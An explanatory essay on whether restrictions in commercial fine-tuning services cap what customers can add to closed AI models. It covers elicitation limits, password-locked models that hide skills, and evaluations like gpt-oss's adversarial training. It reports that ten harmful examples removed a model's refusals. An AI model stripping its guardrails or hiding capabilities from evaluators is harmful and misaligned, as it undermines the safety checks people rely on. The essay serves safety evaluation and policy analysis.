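# Restrictions in commercial fine-tuning services as a limit on what customers can add to a closed model's capabilities

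## How customers train a model they cannot download

A fine-tuning service lets a customer train a company's AI model without holding a copy of it. The customer supplies examples of the behaviour it wants, or a program that scores answers. The company runs the training on its own machines, keeps the resulting model there and charges for its use. Providers advertise the service for ordinary purposes, such as getting answers in a fixed format, keeping a consistent tone or making a cheap small model handle one task well. Fine-tuning matters for safety because it changes the model, possibly after the developer has run its safety tests.

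A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Google's Gemini, keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to servers run by the developer or a partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those OpenAI publishes under the name gpt-oss, and train them by any method, on any data, for as long as they can afford. Customers of a closed model train it through a web form with a few fields, or through an API that offers the same options in code.

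How much that difference protects anyone is disputed. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concluded that customer fine-tuning brings the risk of a closed model closer to that of an open one. At the time, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered or planned some form of it. OpenAI has since started to phase out fine-tuning. It no longer admits new users to its fine-tuning platform, and according to its *Deprecations* page, even active existing customers will be unable to start jobs from January 6, 2027.

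### One job, from file to hosted model

OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* includes a small sample job that trains gpt-4.1-nano, one of the company's cheaper models, to look up the weather. The customer begins by writing a file in which each line is one conversation. For example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the correct response is a call to a weather tool with the city filled in. The sample has ten lines, each for a different city. Ten is the minimum the service accepts, but OpenAI suggests starting with 50.

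The customer chooses what goes in that file, and has more freedom here than anywhere else in the job. The provider sets the format and maximum size, and may screen the contents for harmful material. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, which covers a service that trains many of the same OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, gives a limit of 512 MB per file.

Next the customer picks a base model and a training method from those the provider offers. The choice of model limits the choice of method. On Microsoft's service, gpt-4.1-nano supports supervised or preference fine-tuning, while the reasoning model o4-mini supports only reinforcement fine-tuning.

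Then come the training settings, of which the customer usually sees three or fewer:

- An epoch is one complete pass over the training data. Too many passes and the model starts to memorise the examples instead of learning the task.
- Batch size is the number of examples the model works through before each update to its weights.
- The learning rate governs how far each update moves the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft let the customer set only a multiplier on a base rate, and Microsoft recommends trying values between 0.02 and 0.2.

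OpenAI's sample job used ten epochs, a batch size of one and a learning-rate multiplier of one. With ten examples, that meant a hundred updates, and the job took about fifteen minutes. The equivalent form in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* has fields for a name, a base model, a region and the number of epochs.

The provider also decides which weights training can change. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The cheaper alternative is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Microsoft uses LoRA and describes the effect on performance as insignificant. Google Cloud, comparing full fine-tuning with adapters in general, says full fine-tuning has the potential for higher quality on highly complex tasks. Both companies are describing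 products they sell, and neither description is a measurement of how much an adapter can learn.

While the job runs, the customer can track a few measures, such as the model's error on the training data and on examples held back for checking. The provider saves a checkpoint (a usable snapshot of the model) after each full pass through the training data and keeps the last three. On Microsoft's service, the customer can pause the job, but the resulting checkpoint becomes available only after Microsoft finishes its safety evaluations.

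When training ends, the customer receives a model name to use in requests, which for OpenAI begins with "ft:". The provider keeps the weights and can withdraw the model. OpenAI's fine-tuned models, for example, stop working when the company retires the base model. Microsoft charges by the hour for hosting, even if nobody uses the model, and removes a deployment after 15 idle days, although the customer can deploy the model again.

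The customer can also use a fine-tuned model as the base for another job. Microsoft and Google both document this. A limit on each job may therefore not limit the total change a customer can make over several jobs.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

The weather job uses supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs an input with the output the model should give, and training makes that output more likely. This method suits tasks where someone can write down the right answer.

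In preference fine-tuning, each example has a prompt and two responses, one better than the other. The model learns to favour responses like the better one. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, named after the usual algorithm, recommends preference fine-tuning for subjective qualities that are easier to compare than to specify.

Reinforcement fine-tuning does not need example answers for the model to copy. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores responses. The service has the model answer each prompt several times, grades the answers, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, o4-mini answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half the score comes from choosing correctly between "yes", "no" and "needs review", and the other half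 from a second model's rating of the explanation. Google's version accepts up to 16 scoring functions at once, including code that the customer runs at its own web address. So the customer has a good deal of control over what counts as success, even though it has no access to the training algorithm.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can only strengthen what the model already produces. If every attempt at a problem fails and gets the same score, there is no better attempt to reinforce. A customer who has the answer can show it to the model in a supervised example, even if the model would never have found it.

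### Why developers fine-tune their own models

Before release, developers run capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, which includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target for elicitation at the effort a motivated bad actor would make.

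If the model still fails after all that, the developer can make an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe to release because it lacks the dangerous capability. Such an argument belongs in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) define inability as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They count the developer's own fine-tuning as evidence that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the capability, but caution that a nation state might get a better result with better training data, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities.

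*Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates the difference between inability and control arguments with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant, who could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it. In a control argument, the robber is in jail. Taken strictly, an inability argument has to hold even if users had the model's weights and faced no restrictions. An argument that customers cannot train a model past some level because the service prevents them is therefore at least partly a control argument, which is a reason to examine the service's restrictions closely.

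OpenAI carried out an unusually thorough version of this exercise before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The company could not restrict anyone once the weights were public, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of over a million dollars in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the larger gpt-oss model on biology and hacking tasks with OpenAI's best internal reinforcement learning methods. Overall, the fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on the company's internal tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below "High", its label for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the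 fine-tuned model did not reach High either.

The inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm, now applies to fewer risks for the strongest closed models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so the company has to rely on safeguards in those areas. It reports that the models are still below the High threshold in AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks.

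Even a careful test may not find the most a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can call for a new assessment. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because further training or a new technique might always produce a capability the testers did not find.

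The upper-bound claim is that customers' fine-tuning will not take a model past the level the developer measured after its own fine-tuning. This holds even if the developer did not find the model's true maximum, as long as it reached a higher level than customers can through a restricted service.

### Able, or only willing

Fine-tuning can raise a test score by getting a model to use an ability it already has or by giving it a new one. Suppose a developer has trained its assistant to decline all games, and the assistant plays chess like a beginner when it does play. One customer trains it on ten conversations in which it accepts a game. It stops declining, and its score on a chess test rises from zero to a beginner's score, though it has learned no chess. Another customer trains it on a great many annotated games until it can beat strong club players, which it could not do before.

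If a model was refusing before fine-tuning, comparing its scores before and after doesn't show whether training added a capability or only removed the refusal. Evaluators can address this by starting with a version that doesn't refuse and measuring how much further training improves it. Researchers can also build an unwilling model deliberately. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and measures how much of the hidden skill fine-tuning recovers without the password. The paper treats very large training runs that teach new capabilities as a separate problem.

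Real evaluations mix the effects of fewer refusals and greater ability. On one set of long-form biology questions, gpt-oss as OpenAI released it scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After the adversarial training, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability. They also trained a version only to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero with little or no loss of general ability. That version is the right comparison for measuring what the biology training added. Even after training on data aimed at the weakness, gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, a task where refusals were not the main obstacle.

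Much of the published work on fine-tuning services measures a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. In one typical study, which underlies the Stanford brief, researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with most harmful requests, including kinds that the examples did not cover. Stanford HAI's interpretation is that fine-tuning removed guardrails from behaviour the model was already capable of, which seems right, since ten examples can hardly teach a model to write malware. The finding is alarming for anyone who relies on refusals, but it has little bearing on the upper-bound claim, which concerns ability. A developer that tested a version without refusals has already counted whatever a customer could gain by removing them.

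Customers who want to teach the model something must choose from the provider's list of models. They can change only a few settings and usually train an adapter, and the provider may reject their data or the finished model. The developer had none of these limits, so customers may not reach the level the developer measured.

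## The argument that restricted customers gain less than developers

To get from the developer's greater freedom to the conclusion that its measured level is a ceiling for customers, the argument needs six premises:

1. The developer could use every training setting that the customer can.
2. The customer has no training data, and no grader, that the developer lacked.
3. The developer's test run came close to the best result the developer could have got.
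4. The provider's screening stops customers from training on dangerous material.
5. Customers have no other route to the same gain, such as training an open-weight model.
6. The restrictions stay in place for as long as anyone relies on the claim.

A single false premise can be enough to undermine the conclusion. For example, premise 2 might be false for a customer with a private archive of laboratory records, even if the other premises hold. The argument also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the particular customer, because premises 1 and 2 are about what developers and customers could do, while premise 3 is about what the developer actually did.

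### Why more options mean a higher best score

Let g(s, d) be the model's score on a dangerous-capability test after training with settings s and data d. The settings cover everything about how the training runs, which means the method, number of epochs, learning rate, adapter type, and any sequence of jobs. The data covers the examples, prompts and graders. Assume that the developer and the customer start from the same model and give it the same tools during the test, so that any difference in score comes from the training.

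By premise 1, the developer could have chosen any setting the customer can choose. By premise 2, the same goes for the data. In mathematical terms, the customer's settings and data are subsets of the developer's. Now take whichever combination gives the customer its best score. The developer could have run that combination too and got the same score, so the developer's best possible score is at least as high:

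best g(s, d) among the customer's options ≤ best g(s, d) among the developer's options

The proof assumes nothing about how neural networks learn. It holds even though a larger adapter or more epochs don't always help, because the developer can also choose a small adapter and two epochs if those work best.

However, nobody has measured the developer's best possible score. An evaluation gives the score of one particular run, g(s₀, d₀), with settings and data that the developer's team chose. Neither that score nor the customer's best score can exceed the developer's best possible score, but the proof doesn't show which of the two is higher.

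The measured level is a ceiling for customers if and only if the effect of the restrictions is at least as large as the developer's shortfall. The developer's shortfall is its best possible score minus the score it measured. The effect of the restrictions is the developer's best possible score minus the customer's best possible score.

Chance complicates this a little, because two training runs with identical settings and data can end with different scores. The order of the examples varies, and so do the answers the model samples during training. A customer who runs the same job twenty times and keeps the best model may beat the average result for that job, and the customers of a popular service get many tries between them. The developer could also repeat its runs, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it did.

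### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capabilities after the developer has removed its refusals. The developer then trains it for the task, and it scores 55. With the best possible settings and data, the developer would have reached 70. A customer working within the service's restrictions can reach 62 at best.

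If customers had all the developer's options, the best of them could exceed the measured level of 55 by 15 points. The restrictions cut that margin to 7 points. This is a real reduction in risk, but the best customers could still exceed 55, because the developer's shortfall is 15 points and the restrictions lower the customer's result by only 8.

Changing the numbers shows what it would take for the ceiling to hold:

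| Invented case | Developer's measured run | Developer's best possible | Customer's best | Is the measured run a ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 55 | 70 | 62 | No, the customer passes it by 7 |
| More thorough test by the developer | 65 | 70 | 62 | Yes, with 3 points to spare |
| Tighter restrictions on the service | 55 | 70 | 52 | Yes, with 3 points to spare |
| Test of a non-refusing model, with no training for the task | 40 | 70 | 62 | No, the customer passes it by 22 |
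| Customer with better data than the developer's | 68 | 70 | 74 | No, the customer passes it by 6 |

When the customer has better data, the customer's best score is higher than any score the developer could reach, so premise 2 fails. The developer couldn't fix this by working more on its own data, because even a perfect search would only reach 70.

In the example, if 70 was the best result the developer could have achieved, and premises 1 and 2 hold, then 70 would be a ceiling for customers even if the service had no restrictions. OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss had this form, since it had to assume attackers who had the weights and no provider to restrict them. The restrictions on a closed model therefore help set the ceiling only when the developer fell short of its best possible result or a customer has something the developer lacked. The same is true of screening, in premise 4. Both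 make up for an imperfect test, and the more imperfect the test was, the more they need to make up for.

Unfortunately, the developer in the example knows only two of the four numbers, 40 and 55. It has to estimate the other two.

A developer can also leave room for error instead of treating its measured score as a ceiling. Suppose it regards 60 as the dangerous level and measures 55, but a customer can reach 62. If the developer acts whenever its own measurement comes within ten points of the dangerous level, it will act at 55, and the margin will cover the customer's extra 7 points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new AI laws, commits it to safety margins of this general kind but doesn't specify their size. The framework gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that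 out, even without direct evidence that they were.

### What the developer could do and what it tried

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. The developer runs customers' jobs on its own machines, so it can run any job a customer can. It can also go well beyond the options offered to customers by setting the learning rate directly, training every weight in the model, or training for as long as it likes.

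One condition is that the developer tests the model that customers will train. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they describe as similar in capability to the released one. That difference seems minor, but it would matter more if a developer tested one version of a closed model and then offered a noticeably stronger update for fine-tuning.

The larger problem is that an evaluation covers only the methods that the developer's team tried. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind reinforcement fine-tuning. For hacking tasks they also tried supervised fine-tuning. They had an internal model, a precursor to o3, solve practice challenges, then trained gpt-oss to imitate the successful attempts. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded the attempts to make them more like its own writing. Neither version improved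 the results. For biology they used reinforcement learning, so a customer with access to supervised fine-tuning could use a method that the study didn't measure in that field.

Methods can also fail in different ways. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives several reasons why supervised fine-tuning might miss what a model can do. For example, a model may do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, or the developer may have too few examples for the training to work. A developer that picks the wrong method for a task may measure a low score and never learn that another would have done better.

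A developer could close much of this gap with little effort, at least for settings. A service with three adjustable settings has few enough combinations that the developer could try many of them as if it were a customer. It would need only a good estimate of the customer's best possible score, not the best score it could reach itself. This approach is much harder for data, because the customer has so much freedom over what goes in the training file.

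### Fine-tuning in developers' own evaluations

For the biology half of the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues combined public question sets with OpenAI's own data, including material about hands-on laboratory knowledge created with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They also used data from OpenAI's Deep Research product to train the model to search the web as it worked. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find hidden text.

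Biology scores rose a good deal, mostly because the model stopped refusing and had the browsing tool, but hacking scores barely moved. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss solved any of five simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that the original model never refused these hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of the failures they saw were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early, and training on hacking puzzles did little to fix them.

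Since gpt-oss is an open-weight model, the study doesn't involve restricted customers. But OpenAI had also tried the method on o4-mini, a closed model. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI sent it an early draft with preliminary results for o4-mini, and transcripts of the model's tests after adversarial fine-tuning. These results and transcripts are close to the evidence needed for the upper-bound claim, because customers have been able to train o4-mini through reinforcement fine-tuning. The published paper compares o4-mini with gpt-oss on biology, but it uses a version of o4-mini trained only to stop refusing.

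OpenAI's general policy calls for less testing effort when a model's weights will stay private. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its tests should use a model that almost never refuses, the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Testers should then adjust their effort to the access they expect attackers to have. The framework gives the example of fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

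That example is the closest any developer of a closed model appears to come to relying on limits to access. It suggests that testers can leave out fine-tuning if attackers won't have the weights. This position is weaker than the upper-bound claim, because a developer that skips fine-tuning has no fine-tuned score to use as an upper bound. In the invented example, it would know about the 40 but not the 55. The policy does allow for a new assessment when the company enables fine-tuning, so it doesn't ignore customers who can train the model.

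A footnote in the same framework covers models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes, distils or compresses. If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. The footnote relies on the expectation that such changes seldom add much capability, and does not compare customers with developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the updated framework overall when it came out in April 2025, but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). He called this a quiet reduction in the company's safety commitments.

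Anthropic also tests versions of its models that lack the usual refusals. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of running online influence campaigns that included such a version, called "helpful-only". Redwood Research notes that this approach is convenient because a developer can use one helpful-only model to evaluate many capabilities. Training a model for particular capabilities requires suitable data for each one. Testing a helpful-only model avoids the problem of refusals, but it doesn't measure how much further training could add.

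Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, shows where the upper-bound claim might be useful. For models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the company's products or stealing the weights. A fine-tuning service is a product, so a developer that offers one for such a model would need to account for it in this argument. Anthropic expects the argument to require limits on what the model will do, quick detection of misuse, and precautions against theft.

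No developer of a closed model appears to have stated the upper-bound claim publicly, or to have argued that limits on epochs, learning rates or adapters keep customers below a measured level. The six premises reconstruct an argument that a developer could make. OpenAI's statements suggest the opposite. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI repeats its earlier position that a one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It also says that it may update a model's safety report under EU law if further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, though it's unclear whether training by customers would count.

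In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's upper-bound capabilities. It says the hacking test results are probably lower bounds, since better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. The two descriptions are compatible if "upper-bound" refers to the aim of the test, but they would conflict if it refers to the result.

Some of the newest models may already be past the dangerous level before any customer trains them, so a limit on what customers can add would do little to support an inability argument for them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking capabilities, the top level in its framework, in its upcoming model Astra.

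### How close the test run comes to the best

The best defence of premise 3 is that developers are better at fine-tuning than their customers. They have more computing power, know how they trained the model, and employ people who fine-tune models for a living.

Redwood Research describes a developer comparing the labour and skill of its red team, a group that plays the part of the attackers, with those of the real attackers. The essay argues that a red team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and be more skilled. The team wouldn't outmatch everyone who experiments with AI models in public, but it could read about any better method they published.

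On this reasoning, the gpt-oss team was a strong stand-in for customers, because it had OpenAI's own training software and a computing budget that few customers could match. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI also checked the training settings with its internal researchers to get the best performance, and changed them where necessary. A customer who sets a learning-rate multiplier doesn't have that kind of inside knowledge.

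There is also some evidence that extra effort was adding very little by the end. On the hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, having the model choose between several possible next steps, and picking the best of several complete attempts. None added more than four percentage points. On a multiple-choice biology test, running several copies of the model and taking the most popular answer didn't help. With gains this small, the main run may have been close to the limit of what those methods could do with that data.

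The main objection is that a developer has to finish its test before a release. In METR's review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the seven about better elicitation. The limit ruled out improvements that needed a month of work, or data that OpenAI would first have to create in a laboratory, however promising they were. It applied only to the reviewers' suggestions, so it doesn't show how long the whole study took.

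In its review, METR recommended training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 hadn't outscored human experts. OpenAI added a set of protocols into which o3 had inserted errors, but the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts. An outside reviewer found this gap in the training within a few weeks, which suggests there were others, but filling it didn't overturn the conclusion.

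Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, and explain why. Their training sets were fairly small and covered topics unevenly, with many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic. They also didn't try further pre-training, such as on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. These are mostly shortages of data and time, which money alone wouldn't have solved quickly.

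The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The hacking tests counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded within 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. They think that many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws. A customer willing to make that many attempts could exceed the developer's measured score without better training.

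The size of shortfall that would matter depends on how far the measured score is from the dangerous level, which outsiders often don't know. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classing a model as High in biology. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, set in advance, but it didn't share them. Without the thresholds, readers of the study can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but can't work out how much better a customer or attacker would have to do to change the classification.

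Another developer, Anthropic (2025), cautioned in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the model's sabotage capabilities. The caveat concerns what the model might do on its own, which is a different threat from a customer's fine-tuning, but Anthropic had the same advantages in access and skill that are supposed to make premise 3 true.

There is also no agreed standard for when to stop elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that some further improvement is always possible and leaves open how much elicitation is enough. One cautious rule would be to put in more effort, weighted by quality, than any likely attacker. Google DeepMind thinks this is probably too conservative and a poor use of time that could go into safety. But a developer that only matches the attacker's expected effort has no margin if it underestimates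 the attacker.

The strength of premise 3 therefore depends on who the customers are. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* considers it likely that evaluators can outperform amateurs, but doubts that they can always match a nation state. Premise 3 seems fairly likely to hold for hobbyists, but much less likely for a specialist company or government laboratory that can spend a year on one task when the developer spent a few weeks on several.

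Even a good test becomes outdated as training methods and scaffolds improve. Redwood Research suggests that developers either forecast these improvements or repeat the test at intervals and respond if the score rises. Repeating the test works for a closed model as long as its weights stay secure, because the developer can still restrict the service further or withdraw it. After an open release, the developer can't take the model back if a later test gives a higher score.

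## Which models can be fine-tuned, and by whom

The proof that customers can't beat the developer's best possible result assumes that both start from the same model. But the developer can train its newest model, while customers choose from a list of models that are usually older, smaller or both. If m is the starting model, the score becomes g(m, s, d), and the customer's choices of m are a subset of the developer's, as they are for the settings s and data d. The inequality still holds, but the gap can be much wider. A customer can fix a poor choice of epochs by running the job again, but can't get the equivalent of a late-2026 model by changing the settings used to train one from 2024.

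### What customers can train in December 2026

| Developer | Newest model customers can train | Who can train it | A newer model on sale without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Recent users of OpenAI's service, until 6 January 2027 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025), as of May 2026 | Customers in a private preview | GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI |
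| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Google Cloud customers | Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), as of May 2026 | Amazon's cloud customers | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

OpenAI's own service offers few models for fine-tuning. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions for supervised and preference fine-tuning, GPT-4o for training on images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. It listed nothing from the GPT-5 family or later. At that time, OpenAI planned to shut down o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October, along with customers' tuned versions of both. Neither is on its November list of upcoming retirements, which suggests that both have been shut down. Reinforcement fine-tuning therefore seems to have no model left to train on OpenAI's service. The weather job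 in OpenAI's guide would also need a different base model.

OpenAI will retire the remaining models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, on 14 January 2027, and their tuned versions will stop working the same day. A customer who starts a fine-tuning job on 5 January, the last possible day, will have about nine days to use the result. OpenAI can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so a few customers may get longer.

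OpenAI also reduced the number of eligible customers in stages. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Earlier, when OpenAI launched reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, any organisation that had verified its identity could use it, and every paying API customer could fine-tune GPT-4.1 nano, according to McKay's report on the website Maginative. An attacker can no longer open a new account to fine-tune a model and would need control of an account that already trains models and uses them.

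Microsoft sets its own terms for training OpenAI's models. In May 2026, it offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to customers generally and of GPT-5 in a private preview, which it warned might not be available to every subscriber. It also extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, and new customers had until 31 March 2026 to qualify. Microsoft had already announced that customers could keep running fine-tuned models after the base model retired. Customers can therefore still train OpenAI's models through Microsoft after OpenAI's own service closes, though OpenAI will withdraw the newest model on Microsoft's list, GPT-5, on 11 December 2026.

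Google is moving in the other direction. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. All four belong to Google's faster and cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite lines. In June, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed only Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the release notes up to 23 November add no others. The release notes also announce four Gemini 4 models, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, but no fine-tuning for any of them.

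This may be only a delay. Google Cloud opened Gemini 3.5 Flash to both kinds of training within five weeks of its general release, and took 11 weeks to open Gemini 3.8 Flash to supervised fine-tuning. The first Gemini 4 model is less than eight weeks old.

In December 2025, Google Cloud still offered supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from its larger and more capable Pro line. A customer who had built a production service on tuned versions of that model posted *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on Google's developer forum, asking which model to move to. Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down on 17 June 2026, and at the time of the post Google didn't offer tuning for any Gemini 3 model. The replacements Google has since opened to training are all Flash or Flash-Lite models.

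Anthropic's list has the widest gap. Its only entry is Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, which customers fine-tune through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 20 April 2026 as the model's retirement date on Anthropic's own platforms, but Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock. A month later, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) still described fine-tuning of Claude through Bedrock as available. If Amazon has since retired the model too, customers can't fine-tune any Claude model through a standard service.

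The gap between the best model and the best one customers can fine-tune used to be narrower. OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, when it was the company's main model. Customers could then start from nearly the same point as the developer, so the limits on settings and adapters were the main restriction on what they could add.

### The reasons providers give

A provider might not offer fine-tuning for a model for safety reasons, to save money or to keep its product simple. Customers are limited in the same way whatever the reason, but the reason affects how long the limit is likely to last. A provider that withholds fine-tuning because demand is low could offer it as soon as demand rises, perhaps without treating the change as a safety decision.

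Sawers quotes an email to developers in which OpenAI explained why it was closing its service. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI also confirmed that it wouldn't add models during the wind-down. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for use around AI models and so has an interest in the decline of fine-tuning, but the reasons quoted are OpenAI's own.

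The reasons for retiring base models are similar. OpenAI said its April 2026 round of retirements was meant to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model, and it attributed an earlier round to declining usage. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. The short notice is weak evidence of a safety motive, since OpenAI didn't explain it.

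Providers also recommend small models for training because they are cheap to run. OpenAI suggests training a smaller model for a particular task where a larger one isn't cost-effective, and Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) presents a tuned Haiku as a cheaper replacement for the larger Sonnet and Opus. Lower cost explains why a customer might want to train a small model, but not why the larger ones are unavailable for fine-tuning. Anthropic also said that its fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs, but it didn't offer this as a reason for choosing Haiku.

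None of the three developers appears to have said publicly that it excludes its strongest models from fine-tuning to limit what customers can add to them. The exclusion may still be a useful safety measure, but it looks like a side effect of business decisions, some of which could easily be reversed. For example, customers haven't been able to fine-tune any model through the Gemini API, Google's simpler service for developers, since May 2025, but Google says in *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* that it plans to bring the option back.

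### A tuned old model against an untuned new one

If a customer fine-tunes an old model past the capability level that the developer measured for it, the upper-bound claim is false for that model. But the customer has gained nothing new if the provider already sells a stronger model that does the same task better without fine-tuning.

In the earlier invented example, the developer's fine-tuned model scored 55 and the best customer reached 62. Suppose the developer has also released a newer model that scores 65 without fine-tuning, because it judged that level of ability too low to be dangerous. The 55 underestimated what customers could reach, but 65 is still a valid upper limit, and the customer's 62 poses no new threat because anyone can pay to use the newer model. If the newer model scored only 58, the customer's fine-tuned model would be four points better than anything else on sale,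 and the developer would not have assessed any model at that level.

The important comparison is between the tuned model and the best untuned model on the same task. Average scores across many tasks aren't enough, because fine-tuning can make a weak model very good at one task.

Anthropic's announcement describes fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums by recognising insults, threats and explicit content. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, and the model used 85% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that providers bill for) per query. The comparison is with untuned Haiku, so it doesn't show that the tuned model beat a larger one, but a larger model could have scored at most 0.4 percentage points higher on that test.

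Fine-tuning suits moderation well because there are only a few possible answers, labelled examples are plentiful, and much of the difficulty is probably in learning where a particular forum draws the line between rudeness and insult. A stronger model can't work out a private convention through intelligence alone, although a good prompt might explain it. Google Cloud gives similar examples of good uses for tuning. One is writing summaries that replace the speakers' names with "#Person1" and "#Person2", a format that Google considers hard to describe in a prompt. Another is answering questions with an exact phrase from the text.

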